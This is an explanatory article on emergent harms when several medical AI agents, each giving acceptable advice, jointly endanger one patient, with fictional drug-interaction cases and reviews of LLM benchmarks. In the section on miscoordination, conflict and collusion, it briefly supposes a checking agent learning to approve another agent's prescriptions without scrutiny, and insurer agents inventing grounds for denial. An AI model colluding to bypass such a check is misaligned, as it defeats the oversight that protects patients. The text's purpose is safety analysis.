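# Emergent failures when several AI agents and people treat one patient

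## What an emergent failure is when several agents treat one patient

Several AI systems can now give medical advice about one patient at once, alongside the patient's doctors and pharmacist. Each system may answer its own question well, but the patient may still be harmed by following all the answers. Safety researchers call this kind of failure emergent because it results from the combination of advice, not from any single piece.

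In a fictional case, a 58-year-old woman has high blood pressure and a sore knee. The agent managing her heart medicines renews her lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. A pain service's agent suggests two weeks of ibuprofen for the knee. A wellness agent on her phone tells her to replace table salt with a low-sodium substitute, and many of these consist largely of potassium chloride. Each product is easy to buy or get on prescription, and each recommendation is ordinary on its own. But all three can raise the potassium in her blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Neither the pain agent nor the wellness agent has information about the lisinopril.

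### Agents and the ways they come to share a patient

An agent is a language model that has a role, some information and often tools (a pharmacy database, say), and that recommends or takes actions. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 223 studies, uses a narrower definition. It counts a system as an agent only if it works in steps where earlier outputs shape later ones, calls on outside tools, keeps a memory of the task, or coordinates several roles. This excludes a chatbot that answers one medical question in one go. The exclusion makes sense for a survey of engineering, but it matters little to the woman with the sore knee, who would end up with the same tablets if a one-off answer recommended ibuprofen.

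A multi-agent system is any set of agents whose outputs bear on the same patient, whether or not anyone meant them to work together. These systems take four main forms, which differ mostly in who carries information from one agent to the next.

In a designed team, developers build the agents to work together, usually under an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that assigns tasks and assembles the results. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry has an orchestrator for tumour boards, the meetings where cancer specialists discuss a patient's treatment. It combines imaging, pathology, genomics and clinical notes, and *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists it based on a pilot. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, names a deployed system, CLARITY, whose agents work together to handle patient routing, consultation and triage.

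*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) describes a team of agents, tested by researchers, that comes closer to the problem of the knee and the lisinopril. The agents look for conflicts in the treatment of patients with several chronic conditions. An agent acting as general practitioner reads the history, laboratory data and current prescription, sets goals, and lists the conflicts it finds between two drugs or between a drug and a condition. Specialist agents then each take some of the conflicts. When a conflict involves several specialties, the specialist agents state their positions and assess one another's over a limited number of rounds. If they still disagree, a mediator agent proposes a recommendation. All the agents use the same language model, with a different prompt for each role.

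In a pipeline, each agent works on what the previous one produced. The clearest examples come from radiology. *Not Just One Agent* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that write chest X-ray reports in stages. One agent retrieves similar past reports, another writes a draft, others extract the key findings and interpret the visual evidence, and the last ones assemble the report and check its quality. A pipeline is often part of a designed team, but it deserves its own name because an agent late in the chain may never see the original image or record.

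Separate agents come from different suppliers and exchange nothing. Nobody designs this arrangement. Patients create it when they sign up for a second service, and the parts are already on the market:

- OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that US users could connect medical records and Apple Health to the company's chatbot, choosing for themselves what to connect.
- In Utah, where a state office can set aside rules so that companies may try out new technology, an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions for $4 from a list of about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).
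- Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) mentions a separate state agreement with Legion Health, whose AI processes refills of some mental-health medicines.
- Nolla Health's app has prescribed acne creams and gels to Utah patients since October 2026, and the state has approved a pilot in which another company, August AI, would refill medicines for long-term conditions, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

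A Utah resident with high blood pressure, depression and acne could therefore use three prescribing systems from three companies, and ask ChatGPT about the side effects. Nobody seems to have counted how many people do anything like this. The limits on each pilot make it more likely. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* notes that the Doctronic programme excludes pain-management drugs. That is a sensible precaution for the service, but it means users must get those drugs elsewhere.

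Most real arrangements mix agents and people. In the Doctronic pilot's design, the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software works alone and calls in a clinician when its own rules require one. Progress towards that point has been slow. In April the state defended the pilot by saying that a physician still reviewed every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that this was still so. From January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests.

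Nolla's plan is similar but faster. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly after the fact, and then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. For hospitals, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents in November 2026 that operate a computer across different healthcare programs. A clinician and an agent may therefore both be working in the same patient's files.

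Some of this has had little testing. Xu, Li and colleagues find that research on healthcare agents remains largely in benchmarks and controlled settings. Xu, Ko and Kvedar give most of the agents in their table the lowest of four evidence grades, which means no peer-reviewed evaluation. The tumour-board orchestrator is one grade higher. An orchestrator with authority over agents from several suppliers, which would have helped the woman with the sore knee, appears to exist only as a proposal, as does a designed team of agents that carries out treatment without a clinician reviewing it. The first agents to work independently of doctors are separate ones, each introduced for a narrow service, and nobody has the job of looking at their combined effect.

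### The strict sense and the wide sense

An emergent failure in the strict sense is harm from a combination of actions, each of which was acceptable given what its agent knew and was asked to do. A competent clinician who had only the information each agent had should find that agent's action acceptable. Removing any one of the actions should also eliminate or reduce the harm. The case of the lisinopril, the ibuprofen and the salt substitute meets both conditions, at least on the facts given so far.

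The wide sense includes harm that starts with one agent's error but arises, or becomes serious, only because of how the agents interact. Suppose an intake agent summarizes a patient's history and omits mild kidney disease. A doctor with the full chart open would probably notice the omission, but a dosing agent that receives only the summary will not, and an agent that schedules blood tests from the same summary will have no reason to check the kidneys soon. Xu, Ko and Kvedar warn that while a model on its own may produce one flawed output, agents can pass an error through a series of dependent steps before a person intervenes.

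These errors can occur without a chain. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) lists failures that appear while agents confer, even though each agent may have understood the task. In one, two agents draw opposite conclusions from the same test result, ignore the contradiction, and continue their own arguments.

We can test whether a failure is emergent in the wide sense by asking whether the same error would have done as much harm without the other agents. If so, it was a plain error by one agent. For example, a pain agent that recommends ibuprofen to a man who has just reported a bleeding ulcer makes a plain error, however many other agents he consults.

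The comparison also rules out a less obvious case, in which every agent makes the same mistake because they share a model. Services from different companies can run on one underlying language model, and if that model has the wrong maximum dose for paracetamol, all of them will repeat it. Each agent is then wrong on its own, and a test of any one of them could have caught the error, even though the result may look like a failure of the whole system. Teams of agents designed to work together can have the same problem. *AI Consilium* points out that in most studies of medical agents the specialties come from prompts, without dedicated training or outside validation of the agent's competence, so an AI "cardiologist" and an AI "pharmacologist" may well have the same gaps.

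### Three hard cases

The definition leans heavily on the word "acceptable", and the opening case can be altered to put it under strain.

Suppose the pain agent could have asked the woman what else she was taking but did not. Pharmacists routinely ask this before recommending ibuprofen. An agent can also detect that it has no list of medicines, so making a recommendation anyway was not acceptable given the information it had. The failure is therefore no longer emergent in the strict sense, but it is still emergent in the wide sense because the harm also depended on what two other agents had recommended.

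If the pain agent instead asks what medicines she takes, and she answers "nothing" because she has taken lisinopril for so long that she no longer thinks of it as medicine, then the agent has done its part and the failure is again emergent in the strict sense. The distinction between these two versions is only as clear as the standard for what an agent in that role should ask. Pharmacy practice provides that standard for painkillers, but it is much less clear for a wellness app that recommends a kind of salt. People who agree on the definition could reasonably disagree about whether the app did its part.

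The same three agents could also work in a designed team, where an orchestrator merges their recommendations into one plan and sends it to the patient. This time the orchestrator has every relevant fact. If its builders asked it to check the plan as a whole, it made an ordinary error. If they asked it only to collect and format the recommendations, it did what they asked, and the failure is emergent in the strict sense. This distinction matters for prevention, because once an agent or person has the task of checking the combination, the same harm becomes an ordinary failure at that task, which someone can test for and be held responsible for.

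In the last case, three agents that share a model recommend the same wrong dose, and a physician who sees all three recommendations signs the prescription without looking the dose up. The wrong dose is a shared error, but the physician signs because of false consensus, which is agreement among agents without independent checks of the evidence. If the physician would have looked up the dose after a single recommendation, the agreement turned a correctable mistake into harm, and the failure is emergent in the wide sense. This would be difficult to prove for a real prescription, because it depends on what the physician would have done after seeing only one recommendation.

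### Whether "emergent" only renames missing information

A sceptic can reply that nothing in these cases is emergent. Doctors have long known that ibuprofen and extra potassium can harm someone on lisinopril, and any of the three agents would probably have warned of the danger if it had seen the full list of what the patient was taking. On this view, the problem is missing information, which has long been a problem in medicine, and the solution is to supply it.

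The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers a version of that solution by examining whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of access against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, because human prescribers also work from partial records.

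Much of the objection is right. The potassium is easy to explain, and one pharmacist with a complete list could have prevented the harm. The difficulty is who could have completed the list. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's chatbot consults a national pharmacy database to confirm that a patient has a valid prescription. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the platform also screens for interactions, in which one medicine or supplement changes the effect of another. These are real safeguards, but ibuprofen and salt bought at a supermarket do not normally appear in a pharmacy's prescription records.

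Laboratory results raise the same problem. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public materials do not show that the system can see a patient's test results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic's list includes sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug that needs blood tests for safe use and, like lisinopril, can raise potassium.

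An agent can ask the patient, as Doctronic's does about side effects and changes in health, but the answer depends on the patient knowing which facts matter. Asking also cannot reveal a fact that does not exist yet. If the wellness agent recommends the salt substitute a week after the heart agent renews the lisinopril, no question at the time of renewal could have uncovered the problem, and a more capable model would also have renewed the drug. No one can therefore rely on a single agent to make up for information it was not given, which is why the failure should keep a separate name. The sceptic's account also fits designed teams poorly, because the agents that ignored a contradiction over a test result had the information and did not use it.

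Earlier work on industrial accidents supports treating the arrangement itself as a cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, such as nuclear plants, parts affect one another in unexpected ways and processes leave little slack for correction. In these systems, small faults that are each manageable alone will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system. In her account, an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because nothing enforced the limits on how the components act together. Perrow's accidents begin with faults, so they resemble emergent failure in the wide sense. Leveson's account also covers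 the strict sense, in which no agent was at fault.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by what the agents are trying to do. A failure to cooperate is called miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs in a market keep prices high together.

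The case of the woman with the sore knee is an example of miscoordination. All three agents aim to improve her health, but their actions are incompatible because none can take the others into account. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors for such failures, two of which matter most here. Information asymmetries, where one agent has facts that another lacks, underlie most failures in the strict sense. Network effects include the spread of errors from agent to agent, which produces failures in the wide sense, and correlated failures among similar agents, such as the shared wrong dose.

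A third factor on the list, "emergent agency", refers to new goals or capabilities that appear when harmless systems combine. It is not the right heading for this subject, because three pieces of good advice can raise a patient's potassium without any new goal or capability appearing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses "emergent" more loosely, for any harmful behaviour of the whole system that no agent's design intended. It lists coordination failures separately, as cases where agents work at cross-purposes, and the potassium case would fit under either entry.

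Collusion is the least likely of the three types in medicine, but it could occur if an agent assigned to check another's prescriptions learned to approve them without proper scrutiny. False consensus can look similar, but the agents agree because they share a blind spot, not because they are cooperating to bypass a safeguard.

Conflict is a more practical worry, because some of the agents around a patient work for somebody else. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and products such as Cohere Health's already automate those decisions. Xu, Ko and Kvedar note that agents in this role might also find new grounds for denial or tighten the criteria for approval. A clinic's agent could then recommend the safer drug for a patient while the insurer's agent approves only the cheaper one. A complete list of medicines would help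 less here than for the woman with the sore knee, since the insurer's agent might have the list and still refuse the safer drug.

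## Recommendations that are acceptable alone and dangerous together

The woman on lisinopril was at risk because all three products could raise her potassium. Medicines and supplements can combine to do harm in several other ways. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and some give the patient no sign that anything is wrong.

### How products combine to do harm

Two products may be dangerous together because both raise the same risk. Apixaban and warfarin are anticoagulants, which slow blood clotting and so help prevent strokes. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug, or NSAID. These drugs damage the lining of the stomach and gut and make it harder for platelets to plug a wound. A patient who takes an NSAID with an anticoagulant is therefore more likely to start bleeding and slower to stop. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving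 Direct Oral Anticoagulants* cites a Danish study of 51,794 people on anticoagulants, in which those who also took an NSAID had about twice the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* reports 45 cases of major bleeding of any kind per 1,000 person-years with an NSAID and 17 without. People who need a painkiller may already be sicker, which could explain part of the gap. But the mechanism is clear and the studies agree, so the evidence that this combination increases bleeding is strong.

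A supplement can also change how quickly the body gets rid of a drug. St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, contains hyperforin, which switches on a receptor in liver and gut cells that detects foreign chemicals. The cells respond by making more CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many common drugs, and more of a pump that pushes drugs back into the gut. The level of the drug in the blood then falls, even though the dose hasn't changed.

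This has seriously harmed transplant patients. Nicolussi, Drewe and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical relevance of St. John's wort drug interactions revisited*, describe two people who began to reject their transplanted hearts after taking the herb. It had lowered their levels of ciclosporin, the drug that stops the immune system from attacking a transplant, and the levels recovered when they stopped taking the herb. *Cyclosporine and Herbal Supplement Interactions* reports a trial in which ciclosporin levels in 11 kidney-transplant patients taking the herb fell by 41–46% within two weeks.

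The risk depends on the product, though. Nicolussi and colleagues found that every clinically relevant case involved a product rich in hyperforin, and that trials of low-hyperforin products showed no relevant interaction. One author works for a herbal-medicine company, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but the finding fits the mechanism. Hyperforin content ranged from under 0.5 mg to 13 mg per unit among 33 products sold in Germany, so an agent that recommends "St John's wort" without naming a product leaves the size of the risk unknown.

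The evidence that St John's wort lowers apixaban levels is indirect. Fernandez, Lenoir and colleagues (2020), in *Drug interactions with apixaban*, found 15 interaction studies published up to August 2018, none of which tested the herb. The nearest evidence is for rifampicin, an antibiotic that acts on the same receptor, usually more strongly. It cut exposure to apixaban by 54%. *Pharmacogenetics of Direct Oral Anticoagulants* lists St John's wort among the substances that may lower apixaban levels. In Swedish records analysed in *Bleeding and thromboembolism due to drug-drug interactions*, patients who combined apixaban with any drug of this type had more clots in their veins (hazard ratio 1.58), but the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 2.5, so the true effect could be close to zero. The evidence for warfarin is more direct. *Updates on the Clinical Evidenced Herb-Warfarin Interactions*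 describes a trial in 12 healthy people in which St John's wort reduced exposure to warfarin by about 25%.

The herb can also add to the effect of an antidepressant. Sertraline, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), leaves more of the chemical messenger serotonin active between nerve cells, and St John's wort does something similar. Too much serotonin causes agitation, tremor and fever, and severe cases can be fatal. *Commonly Used Dietary Supplements on Coagulation Function during Surgery* warns that combining the two may have this effect, based on the mechanism and on case reports, which cannot show how often it happens.

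Duplicate therapy can cause harm even when no drugs interact. Suppose one service recommends two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, the usual adult maximum, and another recommends a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Each recommendation follows the packet instructions, but the total dose could be nearly double the limit. *Multidrug use positively correlates with high-risk prescriptions in the Japanese elderly* (Arai, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) classed overlapping prescriptions of drugs with the same mechanism as high-risk in hospital outpatients aged 65 or over. Software that checks only for interactions between different drugs can miss this problem, because detecting it requires adding up the doses.

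Some combinations become dangerous only when a third drug is added. The kidneys need a certain pressure to filter blood. A diuretic removes salt and water, which can lower that pressure. The kidneys normally compensate by widening the small vessels that bring blood into their filters and narrowing the ones that carry it away. An NSAID interferes with the widening, and an ACE inhibitor (a blood-pressure drug such as lisinopril or ramipril) interferes with the narrowing. A patient who takes all three therefore has little ability to compensate for a drop in pressure.

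Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013, *BMJ*) studied sudden kidney injury in 487,372 people on blood-pressure drugs. The rate was 31% higher in people who took an NSAID with both a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor (or a closely related drug) than in those who took only the two blood-pressure drugs, and 82% higher in the first 30 days. The researchers found no clear increase when people combined an NSAID with only one of the two. An agent that checks drugs two at a time could therefore approve every pair and miss the risk of taking all three together.

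### One patient, three agents and ten products

These mechanisms can all operate in one person. In a fictional example, a 71-year-old man has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Three separate agents advise him over a year.

In January, his heart clinic's agent reviews the renewal of four drugs: apixaban, bisoprolol to slow his heart, and the ACE inhibitor ramipril and the diuretic indapamide for his blood pressure. The agent has his blood tests, which are normal, and it checks the four drugs against one another. Doctors prescribe this combination every day, so the agent approves the renewal.

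In March, he tells a wellness app that he has felt low since he retired. The app's agent asks what he takes. He assumes the question is about things he buys for himself, so he mentions only a fibre powder. The agent recommends St John's wort, which does not conflict with the powder and is a defensible choice for mild symptoms. *Defined Natural Products as Adjunctive Therapies* pools 18 placebo-controlled trials with 2,922 participants, in which people on the herb were about one and a half times as likely to improve as people on placebo, although large American trials found no advantage.

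Over the next two weeks, his liver and gut probably start to clear apixaban faster. He feels no different, and no test reveals the change because patients on apixaban take a fixed dose without routine blood tests. Regular monitoring might have caught it if he had been on warfarin.

By June, his mood has not improved, and he signs up with an online mental-health service. When its agent asks about his medicines, he lists only the two in his bathroom cabinet, a vitamin B12 supplement and a nasal spray for hay fever. His heart drugs are in a weekly pillbox in the kitchen, next to the fibre powder and the St John's wort. The agent recommends sertraline, a standard first choice, at a standard dose. Sertraline and St John's wort are now both raising his serotonin. Sertraline also makes bleeding more likely, because it lowers the amount of serotonin inside platelets, which need it to clump properly.

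In September, he hurts his back, and the wellness app's agent suggests a week of ibuprofen. It first asks about ulcers and kidney disease, neither of which he has had, and finds no serious conflict with the two products on its list. A careful pharmacist would probably have questioned a man of his age more closely about other medicines, so this recommendation is the hardest to call acceptable. It also raises his risk the most, because ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk from apixaban and completes the three-drug combination that can injure the kidneys.

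We can estimate the bleeding risk with a model from Gomez-Lumbreras, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Estimating the Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding*. The model starts from a base value and adds a fixed amount for each risk factor. For this man, with every product included, the sum is:

Y = −4.67 + 0.144 (apixaban) + 0.916 (aged over 65) + 0.291 (sertraline) + 0.822 (ibuprofen) = −2.497

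The probability of a bleed is e^Y / (1 + e^Y), or 7.6%. Without sertraline or ibuprofen it is 2.6%, and with only sertraline added it is 3.5%. His estimated risk has roughly tripled since January, and most of the increase came from an agent that had no record of his anticoagulant.

The absolute figures are rough. The base rate for apixaban comes from a trial in which most participants were already over 65, so adding more risk for age probably overstates the total. The model also assumes that each product multiplies the odds of bleeding by the same factor whatever else the patient takes. Gomez-Lumbreras and colleagues tested the model by comparing its scores with those of two older scoring systems, which is a weaker test than comparing them with actual bleeds. The relative increase is easier to trust because it depends mainly on pooled-study estimates for ibuprofen and sertraline.

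The model has no term for St John's wort, which would probably lower his apixaban level. That would not make ibuprofen safe, because it would continue to damage his stomach while his protection against stroke weakened. Correcting the mistake is also risky, because if a fourth agent told him to stop the herb, his apixaban level would climb again over the following weeks. Fernandez and colleagues mention a patient whose level rose fourfold after stopping phenobarbital, another drug that speeds up the breakdown of apixaban.

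### Counting the pairs that no agent can check

The man takes ten products, and his agents have lists of four, three and three. A pair is unseen if no agent has both products on its list. To count the unseen pairs, start with the number of pairs in a list of n products, which is C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2. Ten products make 45 pairs. The heart clinic's agent can check six of them and the other two agents can check three each, which leaves 33 pairs, or 73%, that nobody can check. In general, if agent i has nᵢ of the n products and the lists do not overlap:

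share of unseen pairs = 1 − Σ C(nᵢ,2) / C(n,2)

The share of unseen pairs grows as more agents divide up the same products. Two agents with five products each would miss 56% of the pairs, and five agents with two each would miss 89%. Combinations of three are even harder to catch. Ten products make 120 trios, and the man's agents can check only six of them, so 95% go unseen, including the one that could damage his kidneys.

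The picture changes quickly when agents obtain more of the list, as some variations on the man's case show:

| What the agents have | Unseen pairs, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Three separate lists of four, three and three | 33 (73%) |
| The mental-health agent also obtains the heart clinic's four drugs | 21 (47%) |
| The heart clinic's agent asks for everything, and the man forgets only the St John's wort | 7 (16%) |
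| One agent has all ten products | 0 |

A single agent with the complete list can remove the gap, at least until somebody recommends an eleventh product. But one forgotten item can still matter a good deal. The seven unseen pairs in the third row all involve St John's wort, which is paired with apixaban in one and sertraline in another.

Most unseen pairs are harmless. Seven of the man's original 33 deserve attention: apixaban with ibuprofen, sertraline or St John's wort; sertraline with ibuprofen or St John's wort; and ibuprofen with either blood-pressure drug. He was invented to show the mechanisms, and real medication lists are usually milder. In *Prevalence, predictors, and clinical relevance of drug–drug interactions in outpatient prescribing*, a national study, each extra drug on a prescription added an average of 0.46 to the expected number of interactions. A tenth drug makes nine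 new pairs, so at that rate about one new pair in twenty would interact, and many of those interactions would be minor. The 73% therefore measures how much goes unchecked, not the probability of harm.

### What happens when several people prescribe

Doctors have divided the care of patients for much longer than AI agents have, so their record gives some idea of what to expect. *PRISMATIC* (Ling, Lu and Chen, 2026) describes prescribing errors in patients with several diseases as a failure of coordination, in which each specialist follows the guideline for one disease. Older evidence partly supports this.

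Among 51,587 older people in Quebec in 1990, the number of prescribing doctors was the strongest risk factor for a potentially inappropriate combination of drugs, with odds ratios between 1.44 and 1.71 depending on the type of drug. Patients who used a single pharmacy had a lower risk for every type. Those with a single primary care doctor had a lower risk for heart and psychiatric drugs, but about the same risk for NSAIDs.

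A complete list may not solve the problem. In the same records, only 18–26% of the risky combinations came from different doctors prescribing at the same time. Most of the others presumably came from one doctor who had prescribed both drugs and could have noticed the conflict. Some of those doctors may have judged the risk worth taking, but others must have missed it, and AI agents with full information could miss it too.

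The effect of extra prescribers is hard to separate from the effect of extra drugs. In *Assessment of risk factors associated with potential drug-drug interactions*, a study of 337 people with chronic diseases, the number of prescribing doctors differed between patients with and without potential interactions. But the patients with potential interactions also took more drugs, 7.6 on average against 3.1 for the rest. *Association between number of medications and indicators of potentially inappropriate polypharmacy*, by Campeau Calfat, Turner and colleagues, found that interactions kept rising with the number of medicines, with no safe plateau. If AI services make it easier to start new products, they could increase interactions even when every service has the patient's full medication list.

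Supplements are the part of a patient's medication list most likely to be missing, because patients often don't tell their doctors about them. *Nondisclosure of Complementary and Alternative Medicine Use to Primary Care Physicians* (Jou and Johnson, 2016) found that 42% of people who used complementary medicine in a 2012 US survey had not told their primary care doctor about it. The survey covered practices such as yoga as well as herbs. *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers* (Foley, Steel and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of herbs, vitamins and similar products, and estimated that only about a third of users told their doctors. Rates varied enormously between studies, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for patients talking to a chatbot.

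In Jou and Johnson's survey, the most common reason patients gave for not telling their doctor was that the doctor had not asked. An agent has an advantage over a hurried doctor because it can easily ask every patient every time. But nearly half the patients also thought that their doctor did not need to know. The man with the pillbox thought much the same, and he gave incomplete answers even when asked directly.

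### How well language models recognise the danger

An agent that does obtain both names still has to recognise the problem. Tests from late 2025 gave conflicting results on how well models do this. *RxSafeBench* (2025) presented models with 1,380 drug-interaction cases in simulated consultations, and GPT-4, the best of the proprietary models, got only 30% right. *DART* (2025), which introduced a dataset of Italian regulatory documents on drugs, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched or beat established web-based interaction checkers. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since it is probably easier to judge a list of named drugs than to notice an interaction that a conversation only implies. The material a model can consult also matters. In the *DART* test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, found 23% of the interactions without help and 84% when it had summaries of the official documents.

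A more recent model made the opposite mistake. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked only for major or contraindicated interactions. It produced 726 warnings. UpToDate, a reference tool that many hospitals use, listed no interaction for 349 of the flagged drug pairs, of which GPT-5 had called 323 major and 26 contraindicated. GPT-5 also failed to report 25 interactions that UpToDate rated major.

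The study's headline sensitivity of 70% is a poor measure of detection, because it measures whether GPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on an interaction's severity among patients who already had a serious one. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile, since the paper reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient but at least one serious interaction in 84 of the 101 patients. The excess of warnings is large enough that the finding holds despite these problems. It matters because clinicians who receive seven warnings per patient, most of them false, soon learn to click past them. If an agent flagged most of the man's 45 pairs, his doctor could easily overlook the seven that matter.

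Supplements seem to be harder for models than prescription drugs, but the evidence is thin and dated. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) asked ten systems five questions about each of 26 herbs and supplements, including one about drug interactions. The best general models gave correct responses for 62% of the products. A system that drew on a cancer centre's herb database did so for 92%. The general models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* also found poor performance on supplements, but it included only four questions about them.

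The most relevant test for separate agents hides part of the patient's history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, first gave models the full profiles of 201 patients. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe recommendations at rates of 0.5% or less. They got the whole decision right, including what to avoid, what to monitor and which alternatives to offer, in 32–38% of cases. In another 76 cases, the researchers withheld facts that could change the decision and let the models ask three questions. The same models got the whole decision right in only 3–8% of those cases.

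Some of that drop may be unrelated to the missing facts, because the two sets of cases used guidelines from different parts of the world. Unsafe recommendations also stayed rare, at 2.6% or less for these three models. This is more encouraging than the low scores suggest, since a model that lacks information may give a cautious, incomplete answer instead of a dangerous one. It might not be as cautious with a patient who answers its questions confidently but wrongly. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a similar weakness. It tests whether models approve over-the-counter medicine doses that break the dosing rules, and whether they give a definite answer when they lack the information to decide.

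### Whether this has already happened to a patient

It is unclear whether the combined advice of two AI agents has already harmed a real patient. The argument that it could is based on pharmacology, human prescribing and tests of models' answers. Ling and colleagues give the invented example of a 67-year-old man on warfarin who has muscle aches, and a routine review suggests ibuprofen. The tests by Ceylan, Hou and Wang and their colleagues all measured the quality of answers, not what happened to people who followed them.

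An error by a single tool is much easier to document than a dangerous combination of recommendations. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medicine. The researchers could find the error by asking the tool a question and checking its answer. The same method would have found no error in any of the man's three agents, or at least in the two that prescribed for his heart and his mood.

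Reports of side effects are unlikely to fill the gap. Fernandez and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, for combinations of apixaban, another drug and a particular harm. The most common was apixaban, aspirin and gastrointestinal bleeding. Such an analysis can identify a dangerous pair of drugs but not who suggested the aspirin. Fernandez and colleagues also concluded that reporting seems to be poor at detecting interactions that change a drug's level in the blood. If the man with the pillbox had a stroke in May, while St John's wort was lowering his apixaban level, his doctors might well attribute the stroke to his atrial fibrillation.

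## Facts lost and errors enlarged on the way between agents

The man with the pillbox was at risk because his three agents exchanged no information. Agents in a designed team would communicate, but even agents that can communicate tend to leave out the one fact that matters. And when each agent builds on the previous one's work, a small early mistake can grow.

### A decisive fact that stays with one agent

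Suppose the man's three agents discuss what to do about his low mood. All three have been told that he has felt low since he retired, and can access the guidance that makes sertraline a standard first choice. Only the heart clinic's agent has his apixaban on its list, and only the wellness app's agent has his St John's wort. The information all three share therefore favours sertraline. The clinic's and app's agents each have a reason for caution, but neither has any sign that the other agents lack that information.

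Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how groups of people make decisions. Every member gets the shared facts, which point to a wrong answer. Each also gets private facts, and the right answer becomes clear only when the group combines these. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models built on this design. In one task, four agents choose among three places to shelter. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. A mudslide has also blocked North Hill's walking trails.

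Each agent also has one private fact. One knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. No private fact looks decisive alone, so an agent that has only the river level may see little reason to mention it.

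The researchers made three tasks by hand and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 200 more, and the researchers kept the 57 in which agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models. Before discussion, the models' accuracy ranged from 8% to 22%, mostly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. After discussion, it averaged 30.1%. A single agent given all the facts averaged 80.7%, so the models could usually solve the problem when they had the information. The strongest team, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%, compared with 98% for that model with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy.

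People have the same difficulty. On the three handmade tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, and people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, and reached 73.3% with all the facts. The model reasoned better than the people when both had all the facts, but was worse at getting the facts out of a group.

### Getting the facts into the discussion

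To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one version, a program put all of each agent's information into its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised what the others had disclosed. In a third, the agents had two rounds in which each gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading answer might be wrong. They then weighed the evidence before voting.

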